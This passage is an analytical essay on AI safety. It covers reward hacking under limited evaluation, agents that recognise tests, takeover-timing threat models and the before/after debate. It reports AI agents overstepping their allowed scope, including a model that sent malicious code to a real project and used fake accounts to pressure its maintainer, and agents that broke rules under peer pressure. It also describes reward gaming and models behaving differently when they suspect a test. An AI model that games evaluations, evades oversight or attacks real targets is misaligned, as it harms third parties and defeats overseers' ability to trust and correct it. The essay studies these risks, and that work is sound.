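An agent can also attack just one part of human control, such as the evaluation humans use to judge its work. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, study reward hacking, in which an AI system gets high scores without fully doing what people want. They start from a 1991 result by the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, who showed that workers shift effort from tasks that are hard to measure to ones that are easy to measure.

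Suppose readers care equally about the formatting and the accuracy of a document, but evaluators score only the formatting. An agent that gives equal weight to the score and to what readers want will value formatting twice as much as accuracy. If the quality of each is the square root of the effort spent on it, the agent will spend 80 of its 100 units of effort on formatting and 20 on accuracy. Readers then get a total quality of 13.4, while an equal split would have given them 14.1.

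Wang and Huang prove that some loss of this kind occurs whenever evaluators measure fewer qualities than people care about and the score partly drives the agent's behaviour. They call their axioms undeniable, but the second condition is a further assumption about alignment. An agent that cared only about its readers would divide its effort equally, even if the evaluation were poor.

Wang and Huang's second proved result concerns tools. Each new tool can interact with all the others, so the number of things that can go wrong grows roughly as the square of the number of tools. If every pair interacts, 10 tools create at least 55 qualities to check, and 100 tools create at least 5,050. Evaluators who can check five qualities per tool would cover at most 91 percent of them with 10 tools and 10 percent with 100. Wang and Huang infer that reward hacking gets worse as AI systems gain tools, unless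 spending on evaluation grows as fast as the number of interactions. But their count treats all interactions alike, and evaluators could still check the ones most likely to cause harm.

In both results, the agent takes the evaluation as given. Wang and Huang call this the Goodhart regime, in which humans can improve matters by measuring more. In their Campbell regime, the agent spends some of its effort making its work harder to assess. Producing complicated output may be enough to do this, without tampering with the evaluator's code. Measuring more may be self-defeating if a capable agent can degrade the evaluation faster than humans improve it.

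Wang and Huang conjecture that an agent moves from the first regime to the second at a critical level of capability, B*. In their notation, B is the agent's budget of effort, not the value of a successful attack. As an invented example, take an agent that spends m units of its budget on manipulation and the rest on honest work, and that maximises

√(B − m) + 0.05m.

Honest work has diminishing returns. After 25 units, one more adds about 0.1 to the agent's total, and after 100 units, one more adds about 0.05. A unit of manipulation always adds 0.05. The agent maximises the same formula at every budget, but it puts nothing into manipulation until its budget passes 100, and then it puts every extra unit there. With a budget of 144, it uses 100 units for honest work and 44 for manipulation. Its total is then 12.2 and its useful output is 10. Both would be 12 if it had used the whole budget for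 honest work.

This change in conduct starts small, unlike a takeover. An agent with a budget of 101 puts only one unit into manipulation, so evaluators have some chance to catch it while it does little damage. They can also raise the budget at which manipulation starts to 400 by halving its return to 0.025.

Wang and Huang say they haven't proved that the capability threshold B* exists. They assume that evaluations don't cover more of what matters as agents become more capable, which they call plausible but not undeniable. This assumption is open to doubt because evaluators can use more capable AI too. They also assume that agents can deliberately degrade an evaluation and that the benefit of doing so grows with capability. Under these assumptions, honest work yields more at low capability and manipulation yields more at high capability, so the two returns must cross somewhere. Wang and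 Huang have not shown in general that the returns cross only once, so there may be no single threshold.

A second conjecture, building on the first, is that just above B*, a more capable agent might leave the people it works for worse off, because the damage to the evaluation would outweigh the extra ability. In the example above, useful output only stops growing. For it to fall, manipulation would have to do further harm, for instance by letting the agent neglect work that evaluators used to check.

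### What economists infer about clever agents

Wang and Huang start from principal-agent theory, the study of what happens when one party (the principal) delegates work to another (the agent) who has different interests and knows things the principal doesn't. In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* (2019), a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson draws a much calmer conclusion from this literature. Agents can earn "agency rents", extra gains that arise because principals can't see everything agents know and do. Hanson finds it plausible that these rents grow roughly in proportion to the work. If AI systems did twice as much, people would get about twice the value and lose about twice as much to their agents' self-interest, so they would still gain overall.

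According to Hanson, economists have found many things that make delegation harder, including hidden actions, noisy results and agents who can coordinate. They have not found that smarter agents cause more trouble, other things being equal. Most of their models already assume perfectly rational agents, and the rents those agents gain are usually modest. He imagines a twelve-year-old monarch who needs ministers, and doubts that more capable ministers would leave the child worse off on average. He thinks anyone who claims AI is radically different has to argue for that claim.

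This is a good argument against the idea that intelligence alone makes delegation ruinous. But most principal-agent models assume that courts enforce contracts and that the principal knows every action available to the agent, even if not which one it takes. However rational the agent is, it can choose only among the actions in the model, and overpowering the court isn't one of them. Very few models have a principal who reasons less well than the agent. Economists have mostly studied cleverer agents whose chance of getting away with open theft stays near zero.

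Real child monarchs have not always had that protection. Edward V of England was twelve when he became king in 1483, and his uncle, who was supposed to govern on his behalf, took the throne within three months.

A commenter on the post dismisses this kind of objection as a generic excuse for ignoring a literature, since no literature can explore every combination of assumptions. That's fair when critics merely list assumptions that might be false. But the dispute here is over whether institutions could still enforce the rules against much more capable agents, which can't be settled with a model that assumes enforcement. The assumption is reasonable for AI systems about as capable as the people supervising them, and perhaps for stronger ones if other AI systems help with enforcement. Competition could also hold rents down, because copying an AI system is far easier than training another human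 expert. Modest rents would not rule out an attack, though, because they measure what an agent extracts from its job and not what it later does with the proceeds.

Researchers still use the framework. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) argues that it is the best way to study scheming, in which AI agents secretly pursue their own goals, and that AI researchers have coined new names, such as "deferred subversion", for ideas economists had already defined. The framework can also describe an agent that weakens the terms it works under, as in Wang and Huang's conjectures.

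### Misjudged odds, other aims and many copies

An agent decides whether to attack based on its own estimate of its chance of success, which may be wrong. A commenter on *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* imagines an AI system whose estimate rises by one percentage point a day and which attacks at 23 percent. Its developers see nothing wrong for 22 days. If they could trick it into overestimating its chances by five points, it would attack on day 18, when its real chance was 18 percent. They would learn of the danger earlier, and the attack would be slightly less likely to succeed. But the commenter points out that they may not know the system's threshold, whether it decides this way at all, or how to read its estimate. If its threshold were 99 percent, the same trick would provoke an attack with a 94 percent chance of success.

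Genuine mistakes about their own abilities can also lead AI systems to act in ways that help defenders. A system that overrates its abilities attacks too early and will probably fail, while one that underrates them waits longer than it needs to. If many systems have similar aims, the first to attack is therefore likely to be overconfident.

Boaz Barak replied to the commenter that there would be many copies of an AI system and several companies with systems of similar ability, so defenders might detect some attempts even if every system calculated correctly. Low thresholds support his point, because an agent that attacks at a 25 percent chance of success fails three times in four, and one that attacks at 17 percent fails five times in six. A heavier penalty or a better reward for complying delays the first attack but also makes it more likely to succeed. With complying worth 70, the agent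 waits until it has a 75 percent chance of success.

Having more copies of a model also makes a premature attack more likely. Suppose each copy has a one in a thousand chance of wrongly deciding that it is time to attack. If the copies err independently, a thousand of them have a 63 percent chance of producing at least one premature attempt, and ten thousand almost certainly will. But the copies share the same training, so they may all make the same mistakes or all correctly decide to wait. Systems from different companies probably offer better protection, because their errors should differ more.

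Another commenter asked Barak to suppose that all scheming systems were perfectly allied. A weak system would then leave the attack to a stronger successor, and humans would lose a warning. Redwood Research doubts that successive models would usually share their goals. If training produces misaligned goals more or less at random, two models are unlikely to have the same ones, and a system that cares about its own fate gains little from a successor's victory.

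Barak also objected that the commenter's example assumes an AI system that cares only about escaping and taking over. Redwood Research describes several kinds of misaligned system that might be content with much less, such as one that mainly wants its own well-being, or one that wants paperclips but doesn't value a billion much more than a million. If such a system gets 90 from complying and 100 from a takeover, and the penalty for a failed attack is still 20, it attacks only when its chance of success exceeds about 92 percent.

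A system might also dislike the act of attacking itself. If it counts the act as a loss of 90, it will not attack at any odds, even in the original example, where complying is worth only 10. Tarsney notes that if we know nothing about an agent's preferences, an aversion to seeking power is no more likely than an attraction to it. Developers know more than that, because they choose the training and can try to instil the aversion. But an aversion to particular acts, such as lying or breaking into computers, protects people only if every workable plan requires one of those acts, and a more capable agent has more plans to choose from.

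### A search for treacherous turns in trained agents

*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) is the final report of TrojAI, a US intelligence research programme on hidden behaviours that lie dormant in an AI model until a trigger appears. The programme's evaluation team tested whether reinforcement learning could produce the switch, or treacherous turn, in a neural network. The team used simple environments in which a signal or another agent played the observer, and set the rewards so that an agent would earn more reward by turning. No turn arose naturally in any environment the team tried. However, the team could easily implant similar behaviour by tampering with the training data or by training agents to imitate it.

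This result is evidence that an incentive alone is not enough to produce a treacherous turn. Reinforcement learning strengthens behaviour that has already been rewarded. To learn a treacherous turn this way, an agent has to happen upon the whole sequence, obeying while the observer can stop it and defecting afterwards, often enough for the reward to reinforce it. The system in Bostrom's story works out the sequence in advance, so it needs no practice.

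We can learn much less from this result about agents that can plan this way. TrojAI's reinforcement learning agents operated mainly in MiniGrid, a set of simple grid worlds. In one, the agent sees a seven-by-seven patch of squares and must reach a green square without stepping into lava. An agent can learn this without any idea of what an observer wants or how people would respond to an attack, so it barely counts as a strategic agent. The implanted behaviour shows that even small networks can behave well until a trigger appears and then switch, but finding out whether training would give a more capable system such a policy without anyone intending it requires tests on systems that can reason about who is watching them.

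## What tests show about an agent that can recognise them

An agent that can reason about who is watching it may work out that it is being tested. This matters because developers rely heavily on behavioural tests. They put a model through many trial situations and, if it behaves well in all of them, conclude that it will behave well in use.

### What a clean record is worth

Suppose a model misbehaves in a fraction p of the situations it encounters in use, and testers draw test situations at random from the same mix. The chance that n independent tests all come out clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 0.1 percent and n is 3,000, this chance is just under 5 percent, and it is smaller for any higher p. A tester with 3,000 clean results can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below 0.1 percent. The general bound, which statisticians call the rule of three, is about 3/n because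 e⁻³ is about 0.05.

Even ideal tests give only a modest bound on the failure rate. A model that fails in 0.1 percent of cases and handles a million requests a day fails a thousand times a day. To lower the bound to one in a million, testers need three million clean results. Getting them is expensive but requires no new method.

The rule requires a fair sample. An agent that can tell tests from real use may behave well in every test it recognises, whatever it would do otherwise. Those results would then carry no information about how it behaves in real use. If it recognises 96 percent of the 3,000 tests, only 120 remain informative, and the bound rises to 3/120, or 2.5 percent.

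| Share of tests recognised | Informative tests out of 3,000 | Bound on the failure rate | Tests needed for a 0.1% bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3,000 | 0.1% | 3,000 |
| 50% | 1,500 | 0.2% | 6,000 |
| 96% | 120 | 2.5% | 75,000 |
| 99% | 30 | 10% | 300,000 |
| 100% | 0 | none | no number is enough |

An agent that recognises only some tests changes the problem in degree, because testers can compensate by running more tests, at least while they have the resources. The problem changes in kind when the agent recognises every test, because even a million clean results are then compatible with any failure rate in use.

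Testers seldom know which row of the table applies, because an agent can recognise a test without saying so. The 120 tests it doesn't recognise may also be a poor sample. A request to fix a spreadsheet is much easier to fake convincingly than a chance to seize control of a data centre. If the agent misses some spreadsheet tests but recognises every data-centre test, the unrecognised tests show how it behaves with spreadsheets, but not how it would behave in the situation testers fear most.

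### An agent that suspects a test everywhere

So far the agent has never mistaken real use for a test. If it often does, and behaves well whenever it suspects one, its suspicion protects its users too. Say that it suspects a test in a share t of tests and a share u of real uses, and misbehaves only when it suspects nothing. The bound on its failure rate in use is then

(3/n) × (1 − u)/(1 − t).

When t and u are both 96 percent, the two effects cancel and the bound returns to 3/n. Tests lose value to the extent that the agent suspects it is being tested more often during tests than during real use.

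OpenAI has measured something close to these two shares. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), a Brazilian magazine report, describes a November study in which the company checked how often six models wrote that they might be in an evaluation. Depending on the model, they did so in 57 to 83.7 percent of attempts at one test, and in 4.6 to 23.5 percent of the episodes OpenAI analysed from real use of Codex, its coding agent. If the models wrote down every such suspicion and always behaved well when they had one, the bound would grow by a factor of between 1.8 and 5.9, which testers could make up for.

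Relying on universal suspicion would be unwise, though. An agent that behaves well only because it can't rule out a test may stop when it finds evidence of real use that testers can't fake. Developers would prefer a model that behaves the same whether or not it believes somebody is evaluating it, a property cheema (2026) calls evaluation invariance in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. With an invariant model, t and u no longer matter and the rule of three applies unchanged. Anthropic asks for this consistency in its published principles for its Claude models, but a developer still has to find out whether training has produced it.

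### Whether recognition grows with size

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell when it is being tested. If it grew steadily with model size, developers could forecast how reliable their tests would be on the next model. Chaudhary, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, report such a pattern in four families of models that anyone can download. They describe it as a power law, in which awareness rises as a fixed power of the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model.

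Chaudhary and colleagues measured each model's awareness of testing from its internal activity. They recorded that activity on 203 pieces of text written to contrast testing with real use, then subtracted the average for one kind from the average for the other. The result is a linear probe, a direction along which the two kinds of activity differ. They then used the probe to sort 400 further prompts and scored it by AUROC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen prompt of one kind above a randomly chosen prompt of the other. A score of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For each model, they plotted how far the best layer's score lay from 0.5.

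The power law looks fragile. The paper reports 15 models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters but names only ten in the four families. Two of the families supply two models each, and a third supplies just one. Chaudhary and colleagues left out a fifth family, Qwen, partly because they suspected its training data contained test material. The Qwen models did not become more aware with size. Larger networks also have more layers, so picking the best layer gives them more chances at a high score.

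Manek (2026), in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, used much the same probe on more sizes within each family. In Qwen 2.5, the best score rose from 0.71 at half a billion parameters to 0.79 at 3 billion, then fell to 0.69 at 7 billion and ended at 0.73 at 32 billion. In Gemma 2, it fell throughout as the models grew, from 0.76 to 0.59. The highest score, 0.87, came from a Llama model with only a billion parameters. Manek also checked whether the models had memorised the 400 prompts and found no sign that they had, which undercuts the main reason for leaving Qwen out. None of Manek's families is the same generation as those in the earlier paper, so the earlier trend could still hold in the families where Chaudhary and colleagues found it, but it isn't a general law.

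Model size did change where in the network the signal was easiest to read. In the Qwen models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, the best layer was about 96 percent of the way through the network. In those with 14 and 32 billion, it was 2 to 3 percent of the way through. Gemma 2 shifted in the same direction, but less, and the two Llama models did not. Manek suggests that if a large model has the information before it starts on the substance of a task, making the task harder will not hide the test, so testers should work on making the prompt realistic. But extracting the information with a probe doesn't show that the model uses it. When Manek asked that small Llama model which prompts were evaluations, it did no better than guessing.

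*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) found the same sort of gap across 37 open models. When asked to sort chat transcripts into tests and real use, 24 of the models beat chance. The best model scored 0.714, while people scored 0.819. A tenfold increase in model size added about 0.07 to the score, while instruction tuning, which turns a raw text predictor into an assistant, added 0.05 to 0.17.

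Much of this skill turned out to be sensitivity to format, such as the lettered options and tidy wording typical of exams. When Nayan and colleagues made some tests look casual and some genuine requests look like exam questions, the best score dropped to 0.622 and several good detectors fell to chance. In one model, a separate probe still distinguished tests from genuine requests almost perfectly after rewriting had wrecked the model's answers. Nayan and colleagues also compared six measures of awareness across the models, and only one of the 15 pairings showed a significant correlation. They conclude that the term covers at least three weakly linked things: an internal signal, a skill at spotting tests that mostly tracks format, and the ease with which rewording upsets that skill. With about 35 models, a modest correlation could easily go unnoticed, so "weakly linked" is a better reading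 than "unrelated".

The only further ability that matters for the rule of three is recognising a test and acting differently because of it. Telling 35 models that a grader would assess their answer cut the share of harmful requests they complied with from 18 percent to 13.2 percent. Telling them the situation was real cut it slightly more, to 12.2 percent. When Nayan and colleagues pushed one model's internal activity towards "evaluation", it became more likely to comply with harmful requests, and when they pushed it towards "deployment", it became less likely to. These results for small models do not fit a scheming model that behaves better when it recognises a test. A model might well be less careful in a situation it treats as unreal.

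All of these models are far smaller than the ones developers worry about, and they sorted short texts. An agent that works for hours inside a test has many more clues to examine.

### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, ran one cybersecurity exercise 122 times across seven leading models. An agent had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. Shivam's *UK's AI watchdog catches Anthropic and OpenAI's agent going rogue in test* reports that an agent acted against real targets on the live internet in ten of the runs, and that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of the 19 actions AISI catalogued. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that those 17 actions occurred in 9 of the model's 43 runs. It adds that AISI had deliberately enabled internet access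 and that the test ran without the safeguards Anthropic applies to its general-release models. In the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created fake accounts to press its maintainer into approving it, but a human reviewer rejected the code.

Mythos 5 had written in its reasoning that the maintainer was a "persona", part of the exercise, so it did suspect that something about its situation was artificial, and this suspicion supported the attack. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), AISI's inquiry into the incident, separates two easily confused beliefs. A model that thinks its surroundings are simulated may do things it would not do to real people, in which case tests exaggerate the danger. But if it thinks somebody is checking its alignment, it may hold back, and tests then understate the danger.

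To find out which belief mattered, the researchers replayed the incident with invented responses from the outside world. During long tasks, a model periodically condenses its work into a summary and continues from it. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and added as many as 16 clarifications, each suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise or that the internet was real. They ran each model 25 times at each of nine levels of clarification. They also asked each model directly how it understood the situation.

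After about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But it continued attacking in every run, even with all 16 clarifications. When the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. In *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, Kumari reports a similar result from Anthropic's own replays, in which Mythos 5 began the attack 83 percent of the time and three other models did so between 0 and 13 percent of the time.

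Järviniemi and colleagues think that Mythos 5 engaged in a kind of motivated reasoning when it judged that the target was simulated. A sincere belief would have weakened as the evidence against it grew. When they asked whether the maintainer was real, in 90 percent of its answers the model treated the project's file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign of a planted character, although many human programmers keep such a file. The researchers listed 15 types of invalid argument, all favouring the conclusion that let the model carry on. They suspect that training had rewarded finished tasks too heavily, but they had no access to its details and call their evidence indirect.

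A model's statement that it is in a simulation is therefore weak evidence that it is, and a weak excuse for what it does. In four other incidents that Anthropic described in September, evaluators told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the real internet.

### Better conduct or better recognition

Järviniemi and colleagues then built 100 simulated scenarios with the same temptation. Each gave the model a hacking exercise, a record of failed attempts and a possible route through some outsider's software. This is how often eight models went as far as trying to deliver malicious code, and the main reason they wrote down when they did not:

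| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main stated reason for not attacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | out of scope or harmful |
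| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | practical obstacles |
| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | out of scope or harmful |

The two clean records show how little a count of zero attacks can mean. GPT-5.5 mostly gave up because it did not find a workable way to attack, so its record is evidence about its ability, and a more capable model with the same tendencies might attack. For Opus 5.5, 300 clean runs would give an upper bound of 1 percent on its attack rate if they were independent, but they repeated each scenario three times, so it is safer to count them as 100 tests, which gives a bound of 3 percent. This bound applies to situations as tempting as these, which are rare in ordinary use.

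Mythos 5 raised the possibility that it was in an alignment test in only 2 percent of its runs. The newer Claude models attacked far less and raised that possibility far more often. Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't tell how much of the improvement comes from better alignment and how much from greater awareness of being tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree on this question.

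If Opus 5 had the same inclinations as Mythos 5 and differed only in recognising tests, it would have to recognise more than 98 percent of the scenarios in which Mythos 5 would have attacked to bring the attack rate down from 60 percent to 1. In its own audits, Anthropic looked for signs inside the model that awareness of a test had shaped one of its choices, and found them in 32 percent of Opus 5's transcripts, according to cheema. The audits used different tests and a stricter standard, so the two percentages aren't directly comparable, and a model may recognise a test without leaving a trace. Even so, it seems likely that at least part of the improvement is real.

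The requirement may be getting easier to meet. In Anthropic's audits, the share was 36 percent for Opus 5.5 and 43 percent for Mythos 5.2. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96 percent of cases a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, although considering a test possible is not the same as recognising one.

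In two simulated runs, Mythos 5 reached opposite conclusions about whether it was being tested. In one, it argued that it must have reached the real GitHub, the site where programmers share code, because no exercise could have a genuine security certificate. In the other, it concluded that the exercise was imitating the whole of GitHub. A model that raises the possibility of a test in nearly every situation, including real ones, may be poor at telling tests from real use. If so, its suspicions barely change the limit that test results place on its failures in real use.

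Testers can make it harder for a model to recognise a test. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, found that models from Claude Opus 4.1 to GPT-5 did little better than chance at telling a realistic test from real use. Later models are more capable, so the testers' advantage may not last. In 89 percent of its runs in the 100 scenarios, GPT-6 Astra wrote that the results of its actions were fabricated. It was right, but it still tried to deliver malicious code in 32 percent of them. AISI can't say whether it would do so against a target it believed was real.

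A more direct approach is to change only what the model believes. Nayan and colleagues did this crudely by pushing a small model's internal activity towards "deployment". If developers could remove Opus 5.5's suspicion that it was being tested and the model still refused to attack, they would have good evidence of alignment. cheema complains that Anthropic reports how often Mythos 5.2 is aware of a test but says little about how awareness changes its behaviour, which is the quantity that the bound depends on.

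Redwood Research proposes measuring whether a model can fool an audit, including whether it can notice that it is being audited and carry out a plan without revealing it. If a model lacked those skills, its clean record would be good evidence of safety. But the case for safety would again depend on what the model cannot do, and a model that hides its capabilities could undermine that case too.

Most of these findings depend on reading what models write as they reason, and that text can mislead. Exame describes a trial in which one OpenAI model monitored another for violations in simulated work. The monitor missed 19 percent of them when it saw only the actions, and 51 percent when it also saw the reasoning. The other model's justifications may have persuaded the monitor. A human reader who took Mythos 5's word that the maintainer was a persona would be persuaded in much the same way.

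### Clean tests without any strategy

Tests can mislead even when the agent is not strategic. Mythos 5 gave good answers to direct questions and then attacked, so a tester who relied on questions would have formed much too favourable a view of it. This could have happened without the model recognising the questions as a test, because its training may have carried over better to answering questions than to long and frustrating tasks.

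Tests of a single agent can also miss what happens in a team. Before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July, hundreds of them had been leaving notes for each other in a shared software cache, according to Laurmaa's *AI agents fall for peer group pressure*. One agent acknowledged that the exploit was outside the intended scope, then wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

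One message can't show that the peers made the difference. To test this, Laurmaa's employer, the security company Check Point, gave an agent a task it could complete only by opening a forbidden folder. Its ten teammates were scripted messages. As the number of teammates the agent saw change their minds rose from zero to eight, the share of runs in which it broke the rule rose from 44 to 98 percent. Teammates who argued openly for breaking the rule made the agent less likely to break it. In more than 400 violations the agent never named its teammates as a reason, so nobody would have found the cause by reading its explanations. The company had tuned the scenario so that the agent began close to undecided, and the effect would probably be smaller elsewhere. Even so, a tester who ran only the version in which no teammate changed its mind would have badly underestimated the risk when eight did,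 even though the agent was not gaming the test.

Teammates can also improve conduct. In a Google DeepMind experiment described in *AI agents cheat, can they also catch cheaters?* (The Indian Express), 100 agents worked on mathematical conjectures. Some found a way to cheat within an hour and shared it, but others audited the false proofs, warned their peers and filed complaints.

Testers should be able to tell the two explanations apart, though both can be true of the same model. An agent that games its tests should behave differently when testers alter only the signs that it is in a test. If the tests instead leave out conditions that matter, such as a cheating teammate or a long series of failures, the agent should behave differently when testers add those conditions, even if the signs of a test stay the same.

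A test that leaves out a relevant condition needs a different remedy from a test that the agent recognises. A developer who learns that teammates matter can test agents in teams, and the agents will not adjust their behaviour to defeat the new test. The hard part is thinking of the right conditions beforehand. If an agent recognises tests, each improvement to a test helps only until the agent learns to recognise the new version, and a more capable agent will probably learn sooner. Records of real use partly avoid both problems, because nobody has to imitate real conditions. But failures in real use can hurt people, and an agent that is waiting to misbehave until it is more likely to succeed will have a clean record there too.

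## Whether failures of weaker systems teach how to handle stronger ones

Engineers have usually made new machines safe by building them, seeing what went wrong and changing the design. Cars and aircraft became far safer this way. Many AI developers expect to do much the same. They expect weaker systems to fail first and do limited damage, and to have learned how to handle a very dangerous system by the time one exists. If they are right, a clean test record doesn't have to be strong evidence that a system is safe.

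Learning from weaker systems requires that they fail visibly and that the remedies keep working in stronger systems. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that has long warned about advanced AI, argue that nobody can check the second condition in the one case where a mistake would be fatal.

### The argument from before and after

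Yudkowsky and Soares divide AI development into two periods in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and its online supplement, *A Closer Look at Before and After*. In the "Before" period, no AI system can take over, so people can notice and correct a system's failures. In the "After" period, some system or group of systems could take over if it preferred to. If its aims are wrong then, it can also stop people from correcting them, so nobody can apply what they learned from the failure.

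Developers therefore have to align a system in the first period, and the alignment has to hold in the second. But all their tests come from the first period, when a system would not benefit from attacking and may behave well whatever its aims are.

Yudkowsky and Soares compare judging a stronger AI by how a weaker one behaves to making your co-worker Bob the mock dictator of a town to find out whether he would be a good dictator of the country. The townspeople are watching Bob and can still throw him out. He can't send the army to intimidate parliament, so his restraint shows little about whether he would do so if he could. Cold Takes' *High-level hopes for AI alignment* calls the same worry the "King Lear problem", after the king who had to judge how his daughters would behave once they held his power.

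Developers might try to fake the second period by convincing a weak system that it could take over and training it not to. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that this works only on a system that is easy to fool. A system that has only heard about a weapon is also in a different position from one that has built it and understands it in detail. With a good enough theory of how AI systems think, developers could instead predict from a system's internal states what it would do with real power. But they would be relying on an untested theory of how minds change as they grow more capable, and those minds might be successors that other AI systems had designed. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that setting several superintelligences to police one another has the same problem, because people would still have only one chance to find out whether it worked.

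A theory can predict well for a long time and still fail in new conditions. Newton's mechanics made excellent predictions for two centuries, but it fails at speeds close to that of light. The warnings were anomalies such as a slight unexplained shift in Mercury's orbit. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a regulator who has to forbid an interstellar launch because of that shift, against the advice of scientists who have abundant evidence for their view.

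None of this requires a sudden jump in capability. Yudkowsky (2026), in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence), gives examples of projects that progressed gradually and still failed irreversibly. NASA's Mars Observer probe flew for 330 days and went silent three days before it was due to enter orbit. The best guess is that fuel and oxidiser vapours leaked past a valve, collected in the feed lines over 11 months and exploded when the engine restarted. NASA had earlier probes to learn from, vacuum chambers for testing and an excellent grasp of the physics, but its ground tests had not reproduced 11 months of slow leakage without gravity.

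France built the Maginot Line, a chain of forts on its borders, based on the lessons of one war with Germany. In May 1940, German troops came through the Ardennes forest, where French planners had expected any advance to be slow enough for reinforcements to arrive. The invasion was continuous too, in the sense that one battalion crossed the border after another, but France didn't have time to rebuild its defences once it saw its mistake.

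Yudkowsky's other space example is the Viking 1 lander, which engineers designed to accept software updates by radio so that they could repair some faults from Earth. In November 1982 they sent an update to protect its ageing battery. It accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, and the lander never received another update. After most failures, AI developers can still retrain a system or shut it down. Yudkowsky has in mind the type of failure that takes away those options.

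### Barak's case for many chances

Boaz Barak, who works on alignment at OpenAI, agrees that AI systems will probably become so embedded in the world's infrastructure that they could do almost unlimited damage if they all turned malicious at once. But he doubts that people would get to that point without seeing the problem many times first. In the discussion of *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, he rewrites the story of Bob to include many generations of Bobs with real jobs. An early Bob does a few minutes of programming. Later Bobs work as interns, then as managers of other Bobs, and perhaps one becomes the real mayor of a town and another runs a province. For the danger to stay hidden, every Bob would have to seem perfectly helpful the whole time, although AI systems are not perfect at anything else.

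Barak also expects failures to grow before they become fatal. There are many possible disasters between a system that leaks private data and one that kills everyone. In cybersecurity, for example, AI might first match a top expert of 2025, then a top hacking team, then the most capable states. If alignment methods were falling behind, the harm should grow visibly and roughly exponentially, as capability does. Defenders would improve too, because they would have their own AI systems to find weaknesses and study alignment.

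Yudkowsky and Soares treat takeover as one event, but Barak points out that it would require several abilities, which are likely to mature at different times. It would also require a willingness to act covertly for the system's own ends. He expects that willingness to change gradually between generations and thinks researchers could measure it. He finds it hard to believe that one generation would instead come to care only about taking over, identify with its successors and wait several generations for one of them to act. A misaligned system that already ran a decent-sized company would have plenty to gain from using the company straight away.

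Barak still thinks humanity could explain away one failure after another and end in catastrophe, having had "many shots and missed them all". In *Six Thoughts on AI Safety*, he concludes that if lessons from present models carry over to stronger ones, as he believes, then a safety method that shows no sign of working now probably won't work later.

Barak also says he could be wrong if a model became able to train a better successor with less computing power, and the successor could do the same. If the first model took eight months to train, the next four, the next two and so on, the whole endless series would fit into 16 months. Growth would still be continuous in a sense, but people would have almost no time to learn from the later models. He saw little sign of this in 2025 and expected the need for new chips and data centres to slow any such process.

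Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), who founded the AI company Mechanize, make a similar case in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. They observe that there is a wide range between a powerless agent and one that can easily take over the world. Microsoft is somewhere in the middle, since nobody could simply switch it off, yet it could not easily wipe out humanity. They argue that AI systems will also pass through this middle range, where people will be able to watch them and correct what goes wrong. Similarly, they say, genetic engineering might after many generations produce humans able to defeat everyone else, but there would be many opportunities to notice problems on the way. They add that OpenAI's models became far more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5 without any single breakthrough in alignment, because the company released models, saw problems and patched them.

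If AI capability passes slowly through the middle range, people can correct the faults that appear there, but not a fault that appears only when a system could win. Barnett and colleagues are therefore wrong to suggest that only an instantaneous change would deprive people of the chance to learn. Microsoft is also a misleadingly reassuring example, because thousands of people would have to go along with any plot, and most of them would refuse or tell somebody. A company staffed by copies of one AI system might contain nobody who would do either.

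Barnett and colleagues' complaint about evidence is stronger. Yudkowsky and Soares say that a system's friendly talk is little evidence of its motives, because developers trained it to talk that way. Barnett and colleagues reply that the same reasoning could explain away anybody's good conduct. A colleague who brings home-made cookies to the office, for example, might be planning to poison everyone. If a theory predicts good conduct from safe and dangerous systems alike, good conduct can't be evidence for it. Bad conduct still can be, and there were some cases of it in 2026.

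### Different conditions can be alike in what matters

Yudkowsky told Barak that smooth growth does not remove the need to generalise, a point he had already made to Buck Shlegeris, who heads Redwood Research. Shlegeris had agreed that a world in which mistakes are fatal differs from one in which they aren't, but argued that the two might be similar in the relevant respects, just as a machine built in America usually works in Australia.

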